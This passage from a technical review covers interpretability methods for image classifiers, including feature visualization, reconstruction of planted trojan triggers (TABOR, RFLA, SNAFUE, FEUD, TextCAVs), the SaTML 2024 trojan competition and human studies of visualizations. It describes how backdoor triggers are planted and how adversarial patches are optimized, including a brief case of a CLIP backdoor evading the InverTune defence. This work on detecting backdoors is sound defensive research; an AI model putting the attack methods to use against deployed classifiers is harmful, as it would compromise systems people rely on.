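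DEXTER can also run several times, excluding words it has already found. On the classifier that mistakes forks for cicadas, this would give later runs a chance to find words other than "cicada".

### Working from probabilities alone

These methods all need gradients from the target model, but a company that sells access to a classifier may reveal only its output probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with written suggestions from a language model.

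UNBOX starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". The image generator FLUX draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under study. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones to see whether it is rising, falling or flat, and checks how far it is below a threshold of 1%. It then looks up the instruction for that combination. For example, if the probability is rising but still tiny, the instruction is to keep trying large changes of subject and setting. One copy of a language model turns the instruction into specific suggestions, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

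The program saves every prompt that reaches the threshold, splits it into words, and has FLUX draw each word separately. The final description is the five words whose images produced the highest probabilities. Saving the prompts keeps one part of an answer from being lost while the search explores another. A class such as "dog sled" might respond to huskies, snow and people in winter clothing, and a single prompt could easily leave one of them out. The search ends when the classifier assigns the intended class to ten images in a row, or after 1,000 steps, which would take about four hours on two high-end graphics processors.

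Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar the five words were in meaning to the class name. For a ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and DEXTER 0.47, while random words scored 0.03. CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons by running photographs through both the target model and CLIP, scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49, DEXTER 0.34 and CLIP-Dissect 0.27. UNBOX's results are impressive for a method with so little access, but the measure rewards finding the class name, which isn't always the most useful answer. For the trojaned classifier, it would give "cicada" full marks and the more useful answer, "fork", almost none.

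Carnemolla and colleagues defend their lower scores with a similar point. If a classifier labels any picture of someone typing as "space bar", then "typing" is an accurate description even though it differs from the class name. That is reasonable, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that UNBOX found a bias or that it failed. It did fail on "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to rely on the texture of dense foliage. Such textures are hard to put into words, so rewriting the prompt did little to help the search.

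### Reweighting natural images

A single best image or prompt can't show the range of images a unit responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a unit by how it would reweight the whole distribution of natural images.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and q(x) its probability in the explanation. They choose the q that makes

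KL(q‖p)

as small as possible, on condition that the average activation under q is at least some level m. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The objective therefore asks for images that activate the unit strongly on average while staying as close as possible to natural images. The solution is

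q(x) = p(x) e^(βa(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher target m requires a larger β.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and a unit's activation is 0 without a fork, 1 for a small fork and 2 for a large one. To reach an average activation of 1.1, the formula multiplies an image's weight by 11 for each unit of activation. Discarding every image without a fork and keeping the others in the same proportions would also give an average of 1.1.

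| Image | Activation | Natural share | Share after reweighting | Share after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | 0 | 90% | 29% | 0% |
| Small fork | 1 | 9% | 32% | 90% |
| Large fork | 2 | 1% | 39% | 10% |

The divergence from the natural distribution is about 1.5 for reweighting and 2.3 for discarding. Discarding also leaves mostly images that barely pass the cutoff, which is one of Zhou and colleagues' objections to selecting natural examples by a threshold. The drawback of reweighting is that nearly a third of its images don't activate the unit at all. Ordinary activation maximization would show only large forks.

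The EnergyDPS method uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in place of p, which nobody knows exactly. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation on this estimate and nudges the noisy image in the direction that would raise the activation. This only approximates the formula, because the exact correction depends on a quantity that is too hard to calculate.

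EnergyDPS uses no prompt, which Zhou and colleagues consider a major advantage. They prove that, for the same average activation, a search restricted to prompts produces a distribution farther from p than the reweighted one, unless some prompt happens to produce exactly the reweighted distribution. They don't prove how much farther, so they also ran the methods on features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside DINOv3, a large vision model. For one feature, which seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4. The other methods, including Pennisi and colleagues' soft prompts, reached about 15, so using prompts doesn't in itself prevent high activation. DEXTER probably did worse because it is restricted to whole words, or because of how it searches. In a small rating study, the soft prompts' images were still harder to interpret than those from EnergyDPS.

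### Visualizing the generator itself

Researchers also want to understand diffusion models themselves. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) look for what activates features inside Stable Diffusion, using a method they call latent visualization by optimization.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image, called a latent, and converts it to pixels at the end. The method adjusts the latent directly. Since a feature may play different roles early and late in denoising, the researchers pick up to three stages when it is most often active and make separate pictures for each. They can also add the amount of noise normally present at that stage, which improved some pictures and spoiled others.

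Starting the search from random latents produced noise for every feature tested. The search therefore starts from an image that Stable Diffusion generates while the feature is artificially strengthened, which is called steering. This risks circularity, because the final picture may simply keep what was in the starting image. One feature provides some evidence against this. Its natural examples had no object in common, but shared a composition along a diagonal. The optimized pictures consistently showed strokes from top left to bottom right, while the steered images showed no consistent diagonal, so the optimization probably added it. However, for another feature, which responded to human figures, the pictures at one of the three stages were plain and resembled the starting image.

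Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the results by eye. They found that features from a sparse autoencoder gave much clearer pictures than individual channels, which tended to mix fragments such as eyes, paws and feathers.

### Which details come from the target model?

With the tiny generator that gives both pixels the same value, the best available image for a unit that computes 5x₁ is still (0.71, 0.71), the same as for 3x₁ + 4x₂. The image doesn't show that the 5x₁ unit ignores the second pixel. Real generators also add details that a unit ignores. If a unit responds only to a bird's beak, the generator will probably draw the rest of the bird too, and perhaps a branch.

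An image generator may add details that the unit doesn't respond to, so not everything in a synthesized image is strong evidence about the unit. For example, the generator may add grass to a picture of a lawn mower because lawn mowers usually stand on grass. This weakens Nguyen and colleagues' argument that grass in such a picture makes it more likely that the unit responds to grass.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that very different pictures can activate the unit about equally. They added a second goal to EnergyDPS, matching CLIP's representation of a detailed description of a great white shark. As they gave this goal more weight, the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against adding outside goals to the search. But the generator's own preferences, represented by p in EnergyDPS's formula,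 could similarly influence which of these pictures the search produces. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the target model.

The best way to test whether the generator imposes its own look on the pictures is to keep it fixed, change the target model, and see whether the pictures change. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The photographs in the altered classes were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for one network, given swapped colour channels for another, and blurred for the third. The same generator as before produced coherent objects for many of the ordinary classes, and cut-up, miscoloured or blurry ones for the altered classes, so it doesn't impose normal layout, colour and sharpness on every picture. However, the alterations were drastic and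 affected every training image in a class, so the experiment is weaker evidence about incidental details such as a branch behind a bird.

The researchers also investigated why some generated pictures showed only part of an object. Only about 2% of the school bus photographs showed the whole bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved these photographs into their own class and trained a new network, the pictures generated for that class showed entire buses with wheels and windows. The generator could already draw a whole bus, so the earlier pictures showed only part of one because of what the unit had learned.

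Networks with known biases provide a similar test. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. These words described the bias well enough to help correct it. The developers used CLIP to pick out training images that conflicted with these associations, and trained a new classifier to do well on them too. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same kind of retraining with the true group labels.

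UNBOX did almost as well, at 88.6%, but its evidence about individual details is weaker. For this task, it captioned generated images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the class, then ranked the descriptions by frequency. This produced "branch" for landbirds. Generators may draw many birds on branches regardless of what the classifier responds to, so it would help to know how often branches appeared in the unsuccessful images.

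DEXTER's reports on age classifiers show the same difficulty. The developers trained one classifier on faces with too many men among people in their twenties and too many women among those in their fifties, and another on balanced data. A language model then wrote a report on each class from captions of DEXTER's images. For the balanced classifier, the report on people in their twenties found no significant bias. The reports on the biased classifier mentioned both imbalances, but they also described a bias in skin tone that nobody had planted. That bias could have come from the classifier, Stable Diffusion or the language model, and the experiment can't show which.

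Two further checks in *DEXTER* are less convincing. In the first, *DEXTER* started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and the final prompts worked as well as before. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but it doesn't address Stable Diffusion's own biases. In the second, *DEXTER* added the most prominent visual cue from each report to a prompt naming the class. The share of images that the classifier recognised rose from 65% to 81%, with improvements in 20 of the 30 classes. For "space bar" it rose from 6% to 57%. But the plain prompt may have led Stable Diffusion to draw a bar in outer space, and then any mention of a keyboard would help by correcting the generator without revealing anything about the classifier.

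Another check is to change the generator while keeping the target model fixed. Zhou and colleagues replaced EnergyDPS's usual diffusion model with one trained only on faces, and an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. This confirms that the generator affects the result, but a quality score can't show which details appear with both generators, and those details are the most likely to come from the target model. Changing the unit can also expose an artefact. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape in a steered image for one channel, then found the same shape for unrelated channels when they used the same random seed.

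The most useful design may be to compare two classifiers with the same generator. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts both the diffusion model's initial noise and the numbers that represent its prompt to maximize one classifier's probability for a class minus the other's. Scenery that both classifiers treat alike doesn't affect this difference. Comparing CLIP, used as a zero-shot classifier, with a standard ImageNet classifier revealed that CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same mistakes on real photographs of such scenes, retrieved from a large internet collection, so the errors must come from CLIP rather than the generator.

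This approach would suit the fork trojan well if the inspector also had a clean classifier. Both networks would recognise a picture of a cicada, so their cicada probabilities would differ little, but adding a fork could raise the probability in the trojaned network alone. However, Augustin and colleagues note that the search can find only failures that appear in images the diffusion model can generate.

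## How are the features that make a classifier fail reconstructed?

To find a fault like the fork trojan, an inspector needs to know what besides cicadas raises the classifier's cicada output. The wrong label, here "cicada", is the target class. The photographs that receive it are the source images, and if the fault affects only one category of photograph, that category is the source class.

### Why picturing the class is not enough

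Maximizing a class output tends to hide a trojan behind the normal features of the class. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore changed Prototype Generation's objective when they entered it in the contest to identify planted trojans. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the change only partly solved the problem.

An image generated from scratch may also miss a fault that appears only in certain kinds of photograph. One trojan that Casper and colleagues planted in their benchmark makes the network label a photograph of a red wolf as a goose when a picture of a strawberry is pasted onto it. During training, they also pasted the strawberry onto other kinds of photograph without changing the labels, which pushed the network to ignore it there. A strawberry on its own might therefore barely raise the goose output. Most of the methods below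 start from photographs and search for something to add to them.

The benchmark has twelve triggers of three types. Four are small pictures, like the strawberry, pasted anywhere in the image. Four are objects that occur naturally in photographs, like the fork. The last four are styles, which a program applies by redrawing the whole photograph with a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain.

### A patch that works anywhere

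Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote down the objective that most of these methods use in some form. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image produced by applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to a patch p and pasting it at location l in a photograph x. The program searches for the patch that gives the largest value of

average over x, l and t of log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))

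where P is the classifier's probability for the target class y. At each step, the program draws new photographs, locations and transformations, and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the average.

Taking the logarithm favours patches that work in every photograph. Suppose one patch gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 in three photographs, and another gives 0.5 in all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.60 compared with 0.50, but its average logarithm is lower, −2.37 compared with −0.69, so the search selects the second. This makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of one photograph. But the fork trojan works on fewer than a third of fork photographs, so a search for a patch that works in every photograph may well produce something stronger and stranger than a plain fork.

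Brown and colleagues printed a patch for the target class "toaster" and put it on a table next to a banana. The classifier went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster". Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. They argue that this happens because a classifier trained to give each image a single label has to learn which object is most salient, and the patch is far more salient than any real object.

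This brings back the original problem, because a patch could succeed by exaggerating the normal features of the target class. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting trojans, calls such features natural triggers. In a face classifier, for example, pasting Brian's nose onto a photograph of Alex may change the label to "Brian", even though nobody planted a trojan. The report describes a test that compares the internal features present in the trigger with those that distinguish the source class from the target class. If the two sets of features overlap substantially, the trigger is probably natural.

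Even a patch that passes this test may not be the planted trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats a trojan as a region of activation space where the network's last layers output the target class. The planted trigger moves images into this region, but other changes to an image can too, and researchers can search for those changes directly. An effective patch is therefore evidence that the region exists, but only weak evidence about what the attacker used to create it.

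### TABOR: learning the shape as well as the colours

Security researchers reconstruct triggers mainly to find out whether someone has tampered with a model. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, extended an earlier detector called Neural Cleanse, in which the program learns a trigger's shape and position along with its colours. It adjusts two grids the size of the image. The mask M is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern Δ holds the colours. The altered image is

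x(1 − M) + ΔM

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The program looks for an M and a Δ that make the classifier give the target class for many images x. The trigger stays in the same place in all of them, unlike Brown and colleagues' patch.

This search always returns something, even when the network is clean. To see what wrong answers look like, Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one trojaned classifier of traffic signs and examined the triggers the search produced. They then added a penalty for each kind of error:

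- **Too large:** the penalty grows with the size of the mask and with any colour outside it.
- **Scattered:** neighbouring values in the mask should be similar, and so should neighbouring colours outside it.
- **Blocking the object:** with the masked area blanked out, the classifier should still give the photograph's correct label.
- **Larger than the real trigger:** the masked pattern should produce the target class on its own, with the rest of the image blank.

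The scatter penalty is a form of total variation. Four separate pixels in the mask add 16 to the penalty, because each differs from four neighbours. The same four pixels in a two-by-two block add 8, or only 4 in a corner of the image, where the block has no neighbours beyond the edge. The lower penalty in corners happens to suit the method of Guo and colleagues, who consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of images. They argue that a trigger in the middle could hide the object and affect how a person would label the image.

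The assumptions suit a sticker on a road sign much better than a fork, which can appear anywhere and at any size. The last penalty also makes the strawberry trojan harder to reconstruct, because a strawberry on a blank background contains no red wolf and so shouldn't produce "goose". When Casper and colleagues applied TABOR to their benchmark, they retuned the penalties, and for styles they used a uniform mask so that the pattern could cover the whole image. The pictures still looked essentially like random noise.

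### Drawing the patch with a generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted patches that people could describe, so they generated them with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Their program changes the activations in one of BigGAN's layers, runs the later layers to produce a patch, and pastes the patch into photographs, where it covers one sixteenth of the area. It then adjusts the activations to raise the probability of the target class, averaged over photographs, locations and transformations as before. The result is a robust feature-level adversary (RFLA). It is robust because it works in many settings, and feature-level because it contains visible features instead of fine noise.

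The researchers could also disguise the patch by adding three terms to the objective. The first rewards patches that look real, as judged by BigGAN's discriminator, which was trained to tell BigGAN's images from real ones. The second rewards patches that another classifier confidently assigns to some class, and the third penalizes patches that this classifier assigns to the target class. The search determines what the patch resembles instead, without anyone choosing it in advance.

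The second classifier must not have the same fault as the trojaned network. If the trojaned network were used to measure the resemblance, it might label a fork as a cicada, and the penalty would then push the search away from forks. For the disguise, Casper and colleagues used separate classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples.

People still had to work out which part of a patch fooled the network. The researchers looked through the patches for anything resembling a natural object, then pasted photographs of that object into the source images, which they call a copy/paste attack. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured balls, so the researchers tried a traffic light. In one photograph, adding it changed the classifier's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. This is a much stricter test than judging whether the patch looks plausible,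 because a traffic light contains none of the hidden patterns that optimization might have put into the patch. It doesn't show how common the effect is, because the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most attacks and present the six photographs, out of 50, in which the chosen picture worked best.

When the source images were traffic lights instead of bees, the patches for "fly" looked different. An image optimized for the fly output alone would not show that the patches depend on the source images.

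In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant called RFLA-Gen, which finetunes the generator itself. Write G(z) for the patch that the generator draws from a random input z. The program adjusts the generator's weights to maximize

average over z, x, l and t of log P(y | A(G(z), x, l, t))

so that almost any random input will give an effective patch. After this training, each new patch takes only one run of the generator, and a researcher can quickly produce a large number and pick the best. The average doesn't reward variety, though. A generator that drew the same successful patch for every z would do as well as one that had found several different weaknesses.

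Both versions of RFLA favour compact, object-like features that BigGAN can draw, which could make unusual triggers harder to reconstruct. Casper and colleagues chose natural triggers, such as forks, that weren't ImageNet classes, so BigGAN had learned to draw forks only as part of other scenes.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, replaced BigGAN with a diffusion model and did without source photographs. At each denoising step, the program nudges the image to increase

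log [P(target class) / P(source class)]

The two probabilities have the same denominator, so this is the target logit minus the source logit, and the other classes have no influence. The program also adds random noise to the classifier's input, because fragile adversarial patterns tend to stop working when noise is added. But the program has no photograph to alter, so an ordinary picture of the target class also satisfies the objective. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore test the result by adding it to held-out photographs of the source class and measuring how far the probabilities shift. They expect a much larger shift in a trojaned model than in a clean one, so the test can help detect tampering even if nobody can tell what the picture shows.

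### SNAFUE: from synthetic patches to photographs

The copy/paste test requires a person to think of the traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". It works as follows:

1. Make 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keep the 10 that fool the network best.
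2. Run these 10 patches and 265,457 natural images through the target model. For each one, record the activations in the layer just before the class outputs. This list of activations is the image's embedding.
3. Discard any natural image for which the target model puts the target class among its ten most likely labels. From the rest, take the 300 whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch.
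4. Paste each of the 300 at random places in 50 source photographs, and keep the 10 that raise the probability of the target class most.

(The first figure is probably a misprint, since the counts given for the separate image collections add up to 245,457.)

Pasting every candidate into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for a single attack. SNAFUE needs only 15,000 runs for this step, plus one run per natural image to compute embeddings that it can reuse for all other attacks. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match and ignores their lengths. Because the embeddings come from the target model, the search finds images that this network treats as similar, whether or not they look similar to people. For example, it found that black and white birds can make an ImageNet classifier label an image as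 a killer whale.

The synthetic patches also contain incidental features, so SNAFUE gives more weight to activations that are consistent across all ten. It measures consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The weight of an activation is 1 minus this coefficient, or 0 if the coefficient is greater than 1. For example, if there were only three patches, activations of 4, 5 and 6 would have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient would be 0.2 and the weight 0.8. Activations of 0, 0 and 6 would have a coefficient of about 1.7 and a weight of 0.

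This removes features that appear by accident, but it can also remove a real second weakness. A feature that appears at equal strength in exactly half of the patches has no influence on the search. For example, if an activation is 4 in five of the ten patches and 0 in the other five, the coefficient is 1.05, so the weight is again 0.

SNAFUE also scales each synthetic patch's embedding by how well the patch fooled the network, from 0 for the worst of the ten to 1 for the best. Taken literally, this scaling should only remove the worst patch, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length.

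The filter in step 3 is a more serious concern for trojans. It is meant to remove pictures of the target class, but it relies on the target model's own labels. If the trojaned network classifies a photograph of a fork as a likely cicada, the filter discards the photograph as though it showed a real cicada. In the benchmark, Casper and colleagues added the four pasted triggers to the pool of natural images, but only two appeared among the final ten for their trojans. The filter may have contributed to this result.

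SNAFUE can't find a feature that no image in the pool contains, and the final images may have too much in common for anyone to tell which shared feature causes the mistake. In one set, several images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass. SNAFUE also works much better when the two classes are similar. Casper and colleagues tried to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of the 1,000 selected patches worked on at least half of the source photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The classifier may have had no natural weakness of this kind for SNAFUE to find.

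### Three entries to the 2024 competition

According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's official page, entrants had to supply ten images or captions for each of the twelve known trojans. They could also try to identify four secret trojans, all triggered by natural objects.

RFLA-Gen2, Yun and colleagues' entry, finetunes BigGAN as before and penalizes patches that resemble the target class, but it also compares the trojaned network with a clean one. A network that has learned to label forks as cicadas may also become more likely to confuse cicadas with classes that look like forks, and comparing the two networks' predictions reveals these classes. For natural triggers, Yun and colleagues chose among patches from several training runs based on each patch's success rate and whether its predicted class was one of these newly confused classes.

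This gives the inspector a second source of evidence, which doesn't depend on how the patch looks. It works best for triggers that resemble one of the network's existing classes. For two of the secret triggers, a spoon and a potted plant, the entry's answers were "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". Both are ImageNet classes, so the answers may reflect the categories available to the method as well as the triggers.

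FEUD ("feature embeddings using diffusion") divides the work between three programs. Moore and Shriver, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describe the sequence:

1. An optimizer makes an adversarial patch, with a penalty for moving closer to five clear example images of the target class. Other terms reduce graininess and increase contrast.
2. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that turns images into text, writes a caption for the patch.
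3. A diffusion model redraws the patch, guided by the caption.

For the fork trojan, the caption was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork", which correctly names the trigger. But the last two steps don't use the target model, so a wrong caption can turn an ambiguous patch into a clear picture of the wrong thing. The caption for the apple trojan described someone holding a blue and green object. The caption for jaguar fur described a dog in the grass, and the one for elephant skin described a plate of food with a banana. These two captions fit the target classes, vizsla (a dog breed) and ice cream, better than they fit the triggers, so the penalty for resembling the target class evidently didn't always work.

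*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) returns words instead of pictures. It trains a linear map h that converts CLIP embeddings into activations in the target model's second-to-last layer. It runs the same images through both models and adjusts h until the converted embeddings are close to the target model's activations. A second map does the reverse, and training also penalizes any change in an embedding after a round trip through both maps. This penalty allows training to include text, which the target model can't process.

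To test a concept c, such as "fork", the program computes

v = h(CLIP(c))

and then multiplies v by the gradient of the class logit with respect to the activations. The product, a directional derivative, measures how quickly the logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of "fork". In this layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every image, and the score requires no images at all once h is ready.

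Candidate words come from a language model. For an ordinary classifier, Nicolson and colleagues asked the language model what usually appears near each ImageNet class, what its visual parts are, and what broader categories it belongs to. The top concepts for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "toad", so the normal features of the class dominate this ranking too. For the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked words by how much higher they scored in the trojaned model than in a clean one. If "insect" scores 10 for the cicada output in both models, while "fork" scores 5 in the trojaned model and −1 in the clean one, "insect" ranks first by score but "fork" ranks first by difference (6 versus 0).

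Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a bias in chest X-rays. They removed patients who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device. They trained a classifier on the remaining images, then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their scores for "collapsed lung". Devices appeared in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The contrast is convincing, but the 13 would be hard to interpret without the biased classifier for comparison. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that irrelevant concepts could come from unexpected features the classifier uses, from errors in h, or from noise in the gradients.

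TextCAVs doesn't require the feature to be compact or easy to draw, but someone has to put the feature's name on the list, and CLIP and the linear map have to represent it well. Its scores are also the same for every source image, so it could list "strawberry" as relevant to "goose" but wouldn't show that the strawberry matters only on an image of a red wolf.

### Features with no clear place in the image

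Most of these methods look for something that fits inside a small square. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver describes FEUD's goal as finding patches, or "little sections of images", that make a model misbehave. A style such as wood grain instead covers the whole photograph. A patch can contain some wood grain, but it may have little effect because the network learned to respond when the texture replaced the surface of everything in the scene. None of the methods in the benchmark or the competition reliably helped people recognise the styles.

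The assumption that a trigger is local can also fail without warning. InverTune, a defence for models like CLIP, starts by optimizing a local patch to find out which class a trojan targets. *GARD* (2026) tests it on a trojan targeting "banana", after replacing the trigger with one that has a different spatial structure. The new trigger still worked on 93.77% of images, but InverTune identified the target class as "screen". When given the correct class, InverTune reduced the trigger's success rate to 3.45%, so the search for a local patch had caused the failure.

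## How are reconstructions tested on people?

To test a reconstruction on people, researchers show them reference images for a unit, set a task that should be easier for someone who understands the unit, and score the answers. Four kinds of task are common:

- People see two new photographs and choose the one that activates the unit more. This measures whether the reference images help them predict how the unit responds to unfamiliar inputs.
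- People see two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and choose the copy that activates the unit more. This measures whether they know which part of an image matters.
- People rate how well the reference images match what the unit responds to. There is no right answer, so this measures only an impression.
- People describe in their own words what the unit responds to. This is closest to what an inspector needs, but someone then has to judge whether the description is correct. The trojan benchmark avoids this difficulty by planting the answer and offering eight options.

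### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can predict activations in the middle layers of a network. They studied channels of InceptionV1 and made the synthetic images with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial of their first experiment, the two new photographs appeared in the middle of the screen. Nine reference images on one side activated the channel strongly, and nine on the other side activated it as little as possible. Participants chose a photograph, rated their confidence on a three-point scale, and then learned whether they were right.

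The scores given earlier, 82% with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones, come from an experiment on 45 channels with ten people who knew about convolutional networks. With natural references, their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average, and they were more often very confident in those answers. When shown only the photographs, without any references, they did little better than guessing.

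The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people. It varied how many reference images they saw and whether these included weakly activating ones. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. Accuracy was higher with natural images in all four arrangements, and it rose more when participants saw extra images. With the same arrangement as the first experiment, the synthetic score was ten points lower than before, while the natural score hardly changed. The advantage of natural images is therefore more certain than its size.

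Experts did not do significantly better than lay people, so later researchers could recruit large numbers of people online. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples overstate how interpretable channels are, by comparing randomly chosen channels with ones picked for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but natural reference images still helped them more than synthetic ones.

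Results differed widely between some channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten experts chose correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with natural ones. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is very few, but these cases suggest that each kind of image sometimes helps when the other doesn't.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They chose about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in all, and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over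 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of those responses passed the checks for attention and effort.

Scale didn't make units easier to understand. With natural references, people scored around 80% on every model, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. Units were also no easier to understand in models that classified images more accurately or made decisions more like a person's.

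Natural references also helped people more than synthetic ones in every model tested with both. The most encouraging result for synthesis came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, as we might expect if resistance to tiny alterations leaves less room for noise. Even so, photographs for the same units helped far more.

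The method for making the images may be part of the problem. Researchers had tuned it mainly for InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that its best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. They therefore adjusted the number of steps and the reward for diversity separately for each unit. They left vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because the standard method gave incoherent pictures, and a published adaptation seemed to work only by adding large amounts of noise. A low synthetic score for a newer model may therefore mean either that its units are hard to understand or that the method produces poor images for them.

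### How extreme photographs raise the score

The two photographs in these tests are far from typical. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each channel. In the nine-image arrangement, they always took one new photograph from the bottom 20 and the other from places 91 to 110, to measure the best performance that the reference images could support.

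Such a wide gap lets people succeed with only a rough idea of the unit. Suppose a channel responds to fur, but someone wrongly concludes from the reference images that it detects dogs' faces. They will still correctly pick a close-up of a spaniel over a photograph of a road sign. A choice between a short-haired dog facing the camera and a long-haired one facing away would expose the mistake.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by repeating their test with less extreme photographs on two models. The reference images stayed the same, but the strongly activating photograph now came from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs exceed that level. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. They also tested the 95th and 85th percentiles with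 natural references, and accuracy kept falling. Units that were easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder ones.

Photographs at the 95th percentile might activate the unit for a different reason from those at the top, which would make the references irrelevant to them. The researchers looked for separate clusters of activations and found a single smooth distribution, which makes this less likely but doesn't prove that the unit responds to the same feature throughout. I take the original scores of 80% or 90% as evidence that people can tell what a unit responds to most from what it responds to least, not that they can predict its ordinary behaviour.

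The weakly activating reference images also make the test easier, because they let people answer by elimination. Someone who sees nine pictures of corn on the "weak" side can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking trials from the 2023 study and replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still did better than chance, answering correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

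The ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order, and Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores can't be compared between models. But the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the results are 23 points out of 40 and 26.4 out of 46.4, or about 57% for both models, so it is safer to conclude that the test can't separate them.

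In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, natural images did better than synthetic ones even in the two arrangements that had no weakly activating references, so elimination doesn't account for their advantage.

### Covering part of a photograph

Two photographs differ in many ways, so a correct choice between them gives little evidence of which difference mattered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by using two copies of the same photograph. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and covered about 16% of each copy with a plain square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

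This task should favour synthetic images, which are supposed to leave out the incidental details that photographs contain.

The researchers tested 18 units under five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 68% |
| Nine natural examples | 66–67% |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 66–67% |
| Natural examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

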